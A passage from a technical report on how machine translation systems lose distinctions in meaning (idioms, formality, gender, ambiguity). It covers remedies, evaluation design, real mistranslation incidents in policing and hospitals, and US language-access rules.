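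### Idioms and ambiguity inside the model

Before a neural model outputs a word, it represents each part of the text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and updates these numbers through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention controls how much each part's hidden state draws on the other parts.

Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022), in *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, used these states to investigate why dedicated translation models handle idioms badly. They translated about 37,000 English sentences into seven European languages. Each sentence contained a phrase that could be an idiom, used figuratively in some sentences and literally in others. A program labelled a translation as word for word if it included a literal translation of one of the phrase's key words, and as a paraphrase otherwise.

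Depending on the language, the models translated 76% to 82% of the figurative phrases word for word, compared with 91% to 95% of the literal ones. This resembles the failure that TIDE detects with paired sentences, although the labels don't show whether a particular translation is wrong.

When the models paraphrased a figurative phrase, they processed it differently from a literal one. In the encoder, the idiom's words drew more on each other and less on the rest of the sentence, as if the phrase were one word. When the decoder wrote the paraphrase, it paid less attention to the idiom's noun and more to the end-of-sentence marker. Dankers and colleagues interpret this as the decoder retrieving a memorised phrase while relying little on the source.

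They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, to tell figurative phrases from literal ones, and tested it on idioms that were not in its training data. The probe did better than chance even on the first layer's input, and improved towards the top of the encoder. The encoder therefore holds some information about figurative use, although the model still translates most figurative idioms literally. The model may lose at least some of the figurative meaning because it doesn't use this information.

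But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use to translate. To test for this, Dankers and colleagues trained a series of simple classifiers to predict from the hidden states whether the model would paraphrase an idiom, then erased the information the classifiers used. When the model translated the paraphrased examples again, an average of 27% to 40% of an idiom's paraphrases became literal, depending on the language. For example, the Dutch translation of "we don't see eye to eye" changed from a normal way of saying "we don't agree" to "we zien geen oog tegen oog", which refers to actual eyes.

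The control weakens this result. When they instead erased information about how common the idiom's words are, 27% to 34% of the paraphrases turned literal, and for German and Swedish the two versions of the experiment did not differ. The experiment shows that good translations of idioms are fragile, but not that the model depends on a specific signal for figurative meaning. In a later thesis, *Memorisation meets compositionality in natural language processing*, Dankers (2025) found that models spread what they memorise over many layers, so there may also be no single place to repair.

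Hidden states may also help detect when a sentence has more than one meaning. Mehrparvar and Pezzelle (2024), in *Detecting and Translating Language Ambiguity with Multilingual LLMs*, studied sentences such as "Andrei and Danny moved the yellow bag and chair", where the chair may or may not be yellow. They used M2M-100 to translate ambiguous and unambiguous English sentences into 14 languages and back. They trained small networks to predict the hidden state of the back-translation from that of the forward translation, then used a classifier to label the original sentence as ambiguous or unambiguous based on the pattern of prediction errors.

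A simple classifier was right 57.8% of the time with Persian alone, compared with 50% for guessing. With all 14 languages, it reached 88.2% and a neural network reached 94.9%. Mehrparvar and Pezzelle conclude that the model's hidden states encode ambiguity.

The evidence is indirect, though. The unambiguous versions often contain extra words such as "both", so the classifier may have picked up on wording instead of meaning.

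The two researchers read the Italian and Persian translations of the sentences that the classifier got wrong. Among the ambiguous sentences, 45% had lost their ambiguity in Italian and 51% in Persian. A human translator could have kept the ambiguity in 86% of these Italian cases but in none of the Persian ones, because Persian grammar or vocabulary required choosing one meaning. A tester who finds a lost distinction should check whether the target language could have preserved it before blaming the model.

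### Whether language models pass through English

Some researchers think that language models have a kind of internal pivot, so that even a direct translation from French into German goes through something like English. Some evidence comes from the logit lens, a method that takes a hidden state from the middle of the model and checks which word the model would produce if it stopped there. In models trained mostly on English, that word is often English.

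Even if this is right, the model may still keep distinctions that English doesn't mark. The English sentence "Can you help me?" doesn't show whether "you" is formal or informal, but a hidden state contains thousands of numbers. Two states can both be closest to the English word "you" and still differ in a way that later produces *du* or *Sie*.

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) gives an example of such extra information. When Llama 3 translated the German for "the red apple" into French, which puts this adjective after the noun, its middle layers pointed to the English word "apple". When it translated from French into German, which puts the adjective first, they pointed to "red". The middle-layer states resembled English but already followed the target language's word order. A third model, mGPT, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, showed no English in its middle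 layers.

The evidence that languages share some internal representation is stronger than the evidence that this representation is English. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, compared a model's hidden states for the same sentences in five languages. The states began in separate groups, moved together in the middle layers and separated again at the end, though Japanese and Korean never fully joined the others. Translations of the same sentence normally had more similar states than unrelated sentences did. Switching off 1,000 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, sharply reduced this difference, while switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. However, Tezuka and Inoue assumed that the shared space centres on English, so their results can't establish that it does.

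Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, argue for a shared space that belongs to no particular language. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which counts word sequences that match a human translation. One score for each source language and one for each target language, with no score for the particular pair, explained 93% of the variation in Llama 3.1's results and 88% in Aya's. We would expect this if a model maps every language into the same space and generates every language from it.

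Two further experiments support the idea. Disabling the ten attention heads (small units within the attention mechanism) that contributed most to translation also made the models worse at multiple-choice questions in a single language. Training Llama on ordinary text, mostly in Xhosa, raised its Xhosa-to-English BLEU score from 16.8 to 24.8, while training it on actual translations raised the score to 24.9. In a smaller model, ordinary text gave about three-quarters of the gain that translations gave.

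However, BLEU is a poor measure of collapse. French and German both have a formal "you", which could make that pair easier than its separate scores predict, but the pronoun makes up so little of most texts that BLEU would hardly change.

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that make it translate. They gave models example translations corrupted in one of two ways, either by mixing up the target languages or by replacing the translations with unrelated sentences. They then restored one attention head at a time to see which ones repaired the damage. They found two largely separate sets, each about 1% of the heads, one for choosing the target language and one for preserving the meaning. Activating both sets made a model translate about as well without an instruction as with one.

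The signal from the meaning heads worked across different language pairs. When the researchers converted it into words, they got a jumble from many languages, not mainly English. But the signal represents the task of preserving meaning, not the meaning of any particular sentence. All 20 translation directions in the study were to or from English, so the study couldn't test what happens to a distinction that two other languages mark but English doesn't.

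Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, explain much of the disagreement by showing that the answer depends on the method. They applied several probes to the same hidden states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. With the logit lens, they found a lot of English. When they instead compared each state with typical states for each language, they found much less English, and the result was often the language of the task. There was also more English in Llama 2 than in the more multilingual Apertus. Bayazit and colleagues say they can't tell which probe is right, because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly.

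None of these studies shows a model losing a distinction in meaning during normal translation. Tezuka and Inoue come closest, but they caused the loss by damaging the model, and they compared unrelated sentences rather than sentences that differ in one small way.

Anyone with access to a model's hidden states could test this directly. They would have the model translate several hundred pairs of French sentences, one with *tu* and one with *vous*, into German, and record the hidden states just before it writes the pronoun. They would then train a probe for each layer to distinguish the two forms on some of the pairs and test it on the rest, with a second probe trained on shuffled labels as a control. If the probe succeeds up to the last layer but the German is still wrong, the distinction is probably lost late, and the probability comparison for decoding is the next test to run. If the probe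 succeeds in early layers and then fails, the model may have merged the two meanings, or it may have stored the difference in a form too complex for a simple probe. The tester can check by copying the hidden states from the *vous* sentence into the translation of the *tu* sentence, one layer at a time. Any layer where this changes *du* to *Sie* still carries the distinction.

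## Reducing collapse and measuring whether the change worked

A remedy has to fit the cause of the loss. A better decoding method can't restore a clue that the system never received, and a more detailed prompt won't help a model whose training data didn't include the idiom.

| Where the loss occurs | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Decoding drops a difference that the model's probabilities still contain | A decoding method that favours wording from which a reader could recover the source |
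| The training translations rarely express the distinction | Retraining on better examples |
| The clue is outside the text that the system received | Sending more text, or stating the clue in the prompt |
| A pivot language doesn't mark the distinction | Translating directly |
| The model doesn't recognise an idiom | A dictionary entry, or a plain paraphrase of the source |
| The source itself is ambiguous | Asking the writer |

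### The informative translator

Cohn-Gordon and Goodman start with an ordinary translation model, S, where S(u | w) is the probability of target sentence u for source sentence w. They add a "listener", L, which sees only u and works out which source it probably came from. If the possible sources are a short list, such as the two members of a contrast pair, the listener's probabilities follow from S, as in contrastive conditioning:

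L(w | u) = S(u | w) / [the sum of S(u | w′) over every source w′ in the list].

The new translator then weights each target sentence by how well the listener would do with it:

new score of u = S(u | w) × L(w | u)^α.

The exponent α sets the weight given to the listener. At α = 0 the translator is unchanged, and raising α puts more weight on clarity relative to the original model's preferred wording.

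In the earlier glasses example, the neutral German sentence was equally probable for both sources, so L is 0.5. The sentence with *gerade* had a probability of 0.40 for "He is wearing glasses" and 0.05 for "He wears glasses", so L is 0.40 / 0.45, or about 0.89. The table shows the scores for "He is wearing glasses" at α = 1.

| German sentence | S | L | S × L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Er trägt eine Brille | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.275 |
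| Er trägt gerade eine Brille | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.356 |
| Er ist Brillenträger | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.006 |

The specific sentence now wins. It does so whenever 0.40 × 0.89^α is greater than 0.55 × 0.5^α, which means

α > log(0.55 / 0.40) / log(0.89 / 0.50) ≈ 0.55.

The numbers for the other source mirror these, so at the same α it is translated as "Er ist Brillenträger" and the collision disappears. If the model had given each German sentence the same probability under both sources, L would always be 0.5 and no value of α would change the ranking.

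A program can't score every possible German sentence, so Cohn-Gordon and Goodman apply the rule at each word instead. In practice, their translator turned "He is wearing glasses" into "Er trägt jetzt eine Brille" and "He wears glasses" into "Er hat eine Brille". The translations differ, but neither is quite right. The first can suggest that he has only recently started wearing glasses, because *jetzt* means "now", and the second means that he has a pair. A method that rewards a translation for differing from one particular alternative can add meaning that isn't in the source.

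### Replacing the list with a reverse translator

In practice, a translation system has no information about which other sentence its source might be confused with. For this case, Cohn-Gordon and Goodman replace the listener with a model that translates from German into English, so the German has to identify the original among all English sentences. At each step, the program takes two candidates for the next German word, completes the sentence greedily from each, and checks how probable the original English is under the reverse model.

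One test sentence was "Isolation keeps the world's eyes off Papua". The ordinary translator produced "hält die Welt von Papua fern" (keeps the world away from Papua), which would also translate a sentence about keeping visitors out. The informative translator kept the reference to eyes, producing "hält die Augen der Welt von Papua fern" (keeps the eyes of the world away from Papua).

They compared the two translators on 750 English news sentences, with α at 0.1.

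| | Ordinary | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU of the back-translation against the original English | 43.35 | 47.34 |
| BLEU of the German against a human translation | 37.42 | 38.29 |

Google Translate produced the back-translations for this comparison, rather than the translator's own reverse model. The translator had chosen its German to suit that reverse model, so the German could have scored well because of quirks in that model, even if it meant little to a reader. A separate system is less likely to share those quirks.

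The gain in back-translation is encouraging, and the other measure didn't get worse. But some changes of meaning barely affect BLEU. If "The gate is unlocked" comes back as "The gate is locked", most of the words still match. Cohn-Gordon and Goodman themselves doubt that BLEU is a good way to compare two sentences in one language. They didn't count how many contrast pairs the new translator kept distinct, so we can't tell from the experiment how much collapse it removed.

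An α of 0.1 also has only a weak effect. In the glasses example, the output would change only if the reverse model assigned the original English a probability about 24 times as high given the specific sentence as given the neutral one. Raising α would fix more pairs but produce more odd wording. It could also favour literal renderings of idioms, since these often translate back perfectly.

If a service doesn't reveal probabilities, a team can still imitate the method by generating ten translations, asking a separate model which member of the contrast pair each one translates, and keeping the most natural one that the model matches correctly. This needs testing like any other change.

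### Stating the meaning in the prompt

With a language model, the simplest remedy is to write the missing information into the request. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, measured how well this works for translation out of English. On a formality test in eight languages, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B used the requested form 95.0% of the time when the prompt named it, where guessing would give 50%. (The score leaves out translations that contain none of the test's formality markers.)

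Describing the situation without naming the form worked nearly as well, at 93.1%, but only after the researchers replaced one description. They had expected "a public discussion forum between two people who have just met" to produce formal address, but in German it did so only 7.4% of the time, compared with 100% when they asked for formality outright. German speakers often use *du* with strangers online, so the model's choice was reasonable. Naming the form is therefore more reliable when a translation needs a particular one.

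For gender, they used sentences whose only clue was in the preceding sentence. The score requires a word with the correct gender.

| What Gemma-3-27B received | Correct gender |
|---|---|
| The sentence alone | 47.0% |
| The sentence and an instruction that the model had drafted from the context | 60.7% |
| The sentence in its paragraph | 67.5% |
| The sentence and an instruction written for it | 72.9% |

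The drafted instruction did worse than the paragraph it came from. The result was the opposite for tone. With drafted instructions, two Gemma models got 71% and 80% of the benefit of carefully written ones, while the raw paragraph helped little or did harm. A summary of the context can evidently convey the tone but omit the one fact that matters. For a distinction on the tester's list, it's safer to state the fact directly, as in "the librarian is a woman".

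Even in the best row, more than a quarter of the sentences are wrong or lack the required word, although the strict scoring counts some good translations as errors.

Instructions can also make translations worse. The small Gemma-3-4B answered in the wrong language or failed to translate for 7.0% of Javanese items without an instruction and 45.5% with one. The 12- and 27-billion-parameter models almost never did this. *FairTranslate* found that prompts meant to improve gender-inclusive French tended to lower the BLEU scores of sentences about men and women.

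Invented detail is harder to notice. Merx and colleagues asked for a French translation of "I am glad that you agree" as a casual, sarcastic message between friends, and got "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement". The informal *tu* fits the request, but *finalement* ("in the end") suggests that the friend had resisted, which isn't in the English. When an automatic judge was given the instruction, it rated the French translations 2.4 points higher out of 100 for preserving meaning than translations made without one. When it was given only the source, it rated them 2.3 points lower. Merx and colleagues point out that some of that drop may occur because the judge wasn't told the purpose, but the *finalement* example suggests that some of it reflects a real change in meaning. A safer prompt states the missing fact and tells the model to add nothing else that isn't in the source.

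### Looking up idioms

When a model doesn't recognise an idiom, a program can search a dictionary and put the meaning in the prompt. In *Exposing the Cracks*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the search returns something wrong. For each of ten translation directions, they took 200 sentences with idioms and supplied either the correct meaning or one of several bad ones. GPT-4o-mini scored each translation from 0 to 3 for how faithfully it conveyed the idiom. The examples in the table use a Finnish idiom meaning "down the drain".

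| Meaning supplied | Example | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Correct | down the drain | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Literal | to Kankkula's well | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Literal, with a change | to Kankkula's house | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Opposite | to good use | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A correct entry for an idiom helps a lot, and an entry with the opposite meaning does about as much harm. Step-by-step reasoning made the harm worse. It often included a statement that the supplied meaning didn't fit, but the translation used that meaning anyway. Another of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, had higher confidence in its translation of the idiom when the supplied meaning was the opposite one, so checking for low confidence won't catch the mistake.

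Sun and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples in which the supplied meaning was wrong but the translation was right. When the prompt gave the opposite meaning for French idioms, the model's score rose from 0.7 to 1.8. When the prompt gave the correct meaning, however, the score fell from 2.5 to 2.2 for French and from 2.1 to 1.7 for Hindi. The model had learned to rely less on the supplied meaning even when it was correct.

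It may be better to look up only some idioms. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to search selectively. In translation from English into Chinese, it searched for 77% of the sentences and averaged 1.85 penalty points for errors, compared with 2.24 for a version that always searched and 2.25 for one that never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the penalties, and a Claude judge had also supplied part of the training signal, so scoring by an independent judge might show a smaller advantage.

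Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger translator, gained little from a dictionary. It averaged 0.99 points without one, 1.12 when the prompt let it decide whether to search, and 0.97 when the trained Qwen model decided. A team with a leading model should therefore test its idioms without a dictionary first, and add entries only for those the model mistranslates.

Dictionaries have two further drawbacks as a way to reduce semantic collapse. A correct entry for "spill the beans" gives the wrong meaning in a sentence about beans on the floor, just as a glossary can mistranslate a word used in its everyday sense. An entry also gives an idiom's meaning but not its style. In *Improving LLM Abilities in Idiomatic Translation*, Donthi, Spencer and colleagues (2025) instead searched for an idiom in the target language with a similar meaning, working with Chinese, Urdu and Hindi. Human evaluators found that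 this preserved the style better.

### Paraphrasing before translation

Another option is to remove the idiom from the source. In *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation*, Liu, Ghosh and Jiang (2025) had Llama 3.3 rewrite sentences such as "He finally decided to spill the beans" as "He finally decided to reveal the secret". They translated both versions and scored each translation against the original sentence with MetricX-24, a metric on which lower scores are better.

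Paraphrasing verbal idioms cut the German error score from 6.87 to 4.48 for the older Opus-MT system, but raised it slightly for Google Translate, from 1.92 to 2.11. Google's Chinese and Russian translations also got slightly worse, though its Czech translations improved. Paraphrasing therefore mainly helps weak translation systems.

Replacing idioms with literal paraphrases before translation also always flattens the text. Once "spill the beans" has become "reveal the secret", the translator receives the same text whether the source used the idiom or the plain phrase. A pivot language can lose a distinction in the same way. This loss may be acceptable in a safety manual.

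The paraphrasing step can also cause the opposite error, by replacing a phrase that the writer meant literally. Liu and colleagues told Llama which phrase to replace, so their results don't measure this risk. When they tested how well GPT-4o could find verbal idioms, it wrongly flagged 27% of the sentences that didn't contain one. Tests of an automatic paraphraser therefore need to include the literal half of each idiom pair.

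### Asking the writer

When the source really is ambiguous, no decoding method or dictionary can determine what the writer meant. *Case Study* (2020), a paper on the ethics of language technology, gives the example of "aunt", which Hindi translates with different words for a mother's sister and a father's sister. It proposes that the system ask which one the writer means.

In *Interactive-Chain-Prompting*, Pilault, Garcia and colleagues (2023) built a system in which a language model writes a question about an ambiguity, the user answers it, and the model translates with the question and answer in its prompt. They tested it on words with several senses, what "it" refers to, formality, and the gender of people with neutral names or job titles. Asking questions consistently worked better than giving the model the background text directly.

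In their examples, choosing the wrong gender for "it" lowers the BLEU score of one Spanish sentence by 44 points out of 100, and choosing the wrong formality lowers the score of a French one by 58. Changing a few words has a large effect on the score of a short sentence, so the figures don't measure harm to a reader. The "user" who answered the questions was another language model with access to the context. Real users may not know the answers, or may tire of the questions.

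Commercial translation tools have also started to ask users about unclear passages. The Star's *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context* (2025) reported the launch of one such feature, and DeepL's *Clarify* page lists it as available for English and German. A general chatbot probably won't ask unless the prompt tells it to. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models can often recognise an ambiguous question but rarely ask for clarification, although it did not test translation requests.

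To limit the number of questions, the system should ask only about distinctions on the tester's list, and only when the target language forces a choice. If nobody can answer, a translator's note or neutral wording is better than a guess.

### A before-and-after test

A change that fixes some pairs can break others or make ordinary translations worse. Campolungo and colleagues checked for such effects well. They retrained translation models on text in which a program had labelled the senses of nouns, then measured both word-sense errors and general quality. On 3,000 English sentences with ambiguous words, the error rate for German translations fell from 12.27% to 11.23%, and BLEU on a standard test rose from 26.34 to 27.26. A version trained with random labels made more errors than the original, which shows that the extra training alone didn't produce the gain.

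They then ran DIBIMT as a second test. German accuracy rose from 24.0% to 25.0%, but Spanish accuracy fell from 26.4% to 25.8%, even though Spanish BLEU had improved. A better general score therefore does not prove that the translator keeps more distinctions.

A team should set aside its final test pairs before it starts adjusting prompts, dictionaries or α. It should divide the pairs by idiom or word, so that none used to develop the remedy appears in the final test. The old and new systems then translate four kinds of material with otherwise identical settings.

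| Material | What the new system should do |
|---|---|
| Held-out contrast pairs | Keep more of them apart, with both translations correct |
| Pairs of paraphrases | Give both the same meaning, without inventing a difference |
| Sentences that leave a detail open, such as "The doctor called" | Add nothing that the writer didn't say or the target grammar doesn't require |
| Ordinary documents of the kind the team translates | Do at least as well as before |

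Bilingual readers should judge the results without knowing which system produced them. A string comparison would accept "Er hat eine Brille". A scoring program should require evidence of the right meaning, not merely the absence of a wrong word. Merx and colleagues found that the official measure for one gender test gives an empty translation a perfect score.

If the team uses an automatic score for the ordinary documents, it should pick one that was not used in the remedy and check some of the results by hand. Automatic scores can penalize the intended change. When Merx and colleagues added instructions, XCOMET-XL scores fell in all five languages they studied closely, while their judge's ratings generally rose. The team should also check that a retrained model still follows instructions. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* tests this by asking for the opposite gender to the one in the source,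 so a model that ignores the instruction fails.

Suppose the old system keeps 140 of 200 pairs apart and the new one keeps 158. Whether that gain is convincing depends on how many pairs changed in each direction. McNemar's test, which Campolungo and colleagues used, compares the number fixed, f, with the number broken, b:

(f − b)² / (f + b).

If fixes and breaks were equally likely, a result above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time. With 30 pairs fixed and 12 broken, the result is 18² / 42, or 7.7, which is good evidence of an improvement. With 55 fixed and 37 broken, the net gain is still 18 pairs, but the result is 3.5, which is below 3.84. If the system samples its words, the team should repeat both runs several times.

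Someone should also read the pairs that the change broke. A new prompt that fixes 30 pairs about tone and breaks 12 about negation passes the statistical test, but a hospital would be better off with the old prompt.

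## Deciding whether a system is safe enough for a given use

Even a well-tested system will sometimes lose a distinction, so whether to use it depends on what readers will do with a wrong translation and how likely they are to notice the error. Reported incidents give some idea of both, though few are proven cases of semantic collapse, because proof requires the system's translation of a second source text, which investigators rarely have.

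### Arrests, searches and court papers

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian worker over a Facebook post. He had shared a photo of himself next to a bulldozer with a morning greeting in Arabic, and Facebook's automatic translation turned the greeting into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reported that the officers had relied on the automatic translation. According to The Forward's *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook Translates 'Good Morning' As 'Attack Them'*, no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, and the bulldozer added to the suspicion because attackers had used such vehicles before. The police soon released him, and Facebook admitted the error.

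Nobody outside Facebook knows what caused the mistranslation. Readers of Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) identified the Arabic word as يصبحهم, roughly "may He give them a good morning". Some suggested that the system had read it as يذبحهم ("he will slaughter them"), which differs by one letter. Another reader found a rare dictionary sense of the original verb, "to attack in the morning". Under either explanation, the system could have given a greeting and a real threat the same Hebrew translation, which would be a false collapse. The readers didn't have its translation of a real threat, so we can't tell from the record whether this happened.

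A traffic stop in Kansas comes closer to a collapse. A state trooper who spoke no Spanish used Google Translate to ask a driver for permission to search his car, and the driver seemed to agree. The trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. The US District Court for the District of Kansas' *Memorandum and Order* of June 2018 explains that Google translated "Can I search the car" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" and translated that back as "Can I find the car?" *Buscar* usually means to look for something. Google could well have given the same Spanish for an English question about looking for a missing car, but nobody kept a record of what the trooper typed or what the driver read.

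The court excluded the drugs from evidence. An interpreter who reviewed the recording had counted nine times when the driver said he didn't understand. The judge also said that an officer might reasonably use the service to learn a driver's name or destination, but not to obtain consent to a search.

A Texas court had accepted nearly the same Spanish in 2017. In that case, though, the officer had first asked in English while pointing to his eyes and the trunk, and the driver had opened the trunk. The situation made the meaning clear even though the verb was imprecise.

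Even a correct translation may be useless as evidence if nobody can vouch for it. Techdirt's *Court Says Google Translate Isn't Reliable Enough To Determine Consent* describes a third case, in which the word at issue was *registrar*, a normal Spanish verb for searching a vehicle. The government offered no evidence of what the word meant, and the court wasn't convinced that the driver had been asked the right question.

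Other failures produce gibberish. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026) recounts a Pennsylvania stop in which Google Translate turned part of a driver's answer into "see a bear for the girl". A court excluded that evidence too. The trooper carried professionally translated consent forms in his car but didn't use them.

Two smaller examples in Colliander (2026), *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, look much more like collapse, although both are second-hand accounts from translators. In a French legal document, "Madame X, épouse Y" means that Mrs X is married to Y, but the machine translated it as saying that she was marrying Y, which would be right for "Madame X épouse Y", without the comma. In a medical text, the machine turned the symbol for "micro" into "milli", which makes a dose a thousand times too large. A system would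 normally leave milligrams unchanged, so doses of 5 micrograms and 5 milligrams would both be translated as 5 milligrams.

An equally small loss could determine the outcome of an asylum claim. Suppose an applicant writes in a statement that soldiers "used to come" to their house, and the system translates this as "came". If the applicant describes several visits in a later interview, the officer may think the story has changed.

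### Error counts in health care

Incidents show that harm is possible but not how often it happens. The best recent evidence on its frequency comes from hospitals. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, used 34 sets of discharge instructions that a Seattle children's hospital had given to families. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated them into four languages. Other professional translators judged the results in 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words, without knowing which version came from the machine. The table shows how often they found an error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

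| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Whole instructions, machine | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

A standard that allowed no serious errors would have rejected more than half of the professionals' Chinese instructions. The Spanish results look less equal for whole documents than for sections, but with only 34 documents, the difference could be due to chance.

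Martos and colleagues rated the severity of errors but didn't test for collapse, so only their examples help to classify the errors. In one, a patient's feeding tube became a "test tube", which is probably a false collapse of two senses of "tube". In another, the machine left out an instruction to take rescue medication, so the translation was the same as if the doctor had never written the instruction. In a third, "changes in sensation" became "changes in poetry", a mistranslation with no obvious second source.

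The hospital had chosen a dedicated translator partly because its staff feared hallucinations from a large language model. Newer evidence on language models is encouraging, at least for Spanish. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 3.5 translate 100 real instructions. Physicians and medical interpreters judged none of the translations unacceptable after discussing one disputed word for "concussion". In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) tested translations into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, using the tools available in September 2024. Reviewers found potentially harmful errors from Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate but none from ChatGPT-4, though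 the study used only four source texts.

Speech is harder to translate than text. In early 2026, Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues read 14 passages of doctors' real speech into the Google Translate voice app for translation into six languages (*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, 2026). A clinician judged 33.3% of the app's translations clinically wrong, compared with 4.8% of the interpreters'. The app's error rate was 14.3% for Spanish and Vietnamese and 42.9% for Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili. In one error, "sciatica" became "cyst". The app may have misheard the word, so some of the errors may come from speech recognition rather than translation.

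### What the rules require

Under eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, US health-care providers that receive federal funding can use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review it if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. An idiom in an otherwise simple letter could therefore be enough to require review.

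The review requirement was still in the federal code on 20 July 2026. A court struck down parts of the wider regulation in October 2025, but only those on gender identity. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections based on national origin, which are the basis for language access. In July, HHS stopped treating unintended unequal effects as discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, but that is a separate law, and the change doesn't remove the review requirement.

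*Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, allows for emergencies. If a paramedic has no other way to communicate, machine translation may be reasonable until an interpreter is available, but a qualified translator must check the output as soon as practicable. The letter also advises providers to warn patients that unreviewed translations may contain errors.

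Rules for AI in healthcare differ by state. California requires a disclaimer on AI communications that no human has reviewed, and Texas requires providers to disclose the use of AI in care (Nguyen, 2026, *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*). A California bill still pending in May 2026 would make explicit that AI without human review doesn't count as a qualified translator.

The federal rule is based on old evidence. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'* quotes the department's finding that every study it reviewed had error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". Newer results for Spanish show that this finding is too broad, but the Somali results show why a regulator might hesitate to drop the requirement for human review. Human reviewers still need the list of distinctions that matter.

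### When the alternative is no translation

Hospitals often don't have a professional translation to offer. Wu, Mackey and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. A rushed translation can take 90 to 120 minutes, according to Martos and colleagues, but several days is more common, and by then the patient has gone home with instructions in English.

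*Beyond translation*, a 2026 review, cites a study's claim that any language assistance improves patients' understanding compared with improvised efforts. The study measured translation accuracy, so it supports the claim less strongly than a trial with patients would. The basic argument is still strong. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 patients would misunderstand an instruction in English, and 40 would misunderstand a machine translation of it. The translation does less harm overall unless the misunderstandings it causes are, on average, at least five times as harmful as those caused by the English.

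A fluent mistranslation can be more dangerous than no translation. Patients who can't read a letter know it and may ask a relative or call the hospital, but those who read a fluent translation that reverses "do not take" have no reason to ask. Machine translation is easiest to defend where the patient would otherwise get nothing and can recover from a mistake, as with directions to a clinic. For dosing instructions, a phone call with an interpreter may be safer than an unchecked machine translation.

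### Setting a rate and sizing the test

The team starts with the list of distinctions whose loss would do harm. For each one, it estimates how many sentences a year depend on that distinction and how many losses it could accept. If a hospital sends 10,000 sentences a year about whether to stop a medicine, and would accept at most ten losses, its tolerable rate is 0.1%. The team should compare this limit with the error rate of professional translators, because a stricter limit might rule them out too.

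The next step is to work out how many contrast pairs the test needs. If a system collapses a share p of all such pairs, the chance that n independent pairs all survive is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n.

With no collapses in 300 pairs, the upper bound on the collapse rate is 0.99%. The true rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate just under 1%, or about 100 collapses in 10,000 comparable sentences.

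| Independent pairs, all kept apart | 95% upper bound | Collapses still possible in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 2,209 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |

The hospital with a limit of 0.1% therefore needs to test about 3,000 pairs for that one distinction and find no collapses. If a test of 300 pairs finds one collapse, the bound rises to about 1.6%. If a program counts only identical strings, the bound applies only to collisions, not to every collapse.

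The same arithmetic applies to published studies. Carreras Tartak and colleagues report 100 acceptable translations, a result compatible with a true failure rate of about one in 34. ChatGPT-4 had no failures in 12 translations, which is compatible even with a true failure rate of one in five.

### Why 300 pairs may be worth far fewer

The formula assumes that the test pairs are independent. Many testers write ten templates, such as "You must not stop taking X" / "You need not stop taking X", and insert 30 drug names into each. The system will probably translate "must not" the same way whatever the drug, so after the first pair from each template, the other 29 add little information. Oddities shared across pairs, such as the underscores in Wang and Hu's Swahili test, also make the pairs less independent.

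Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

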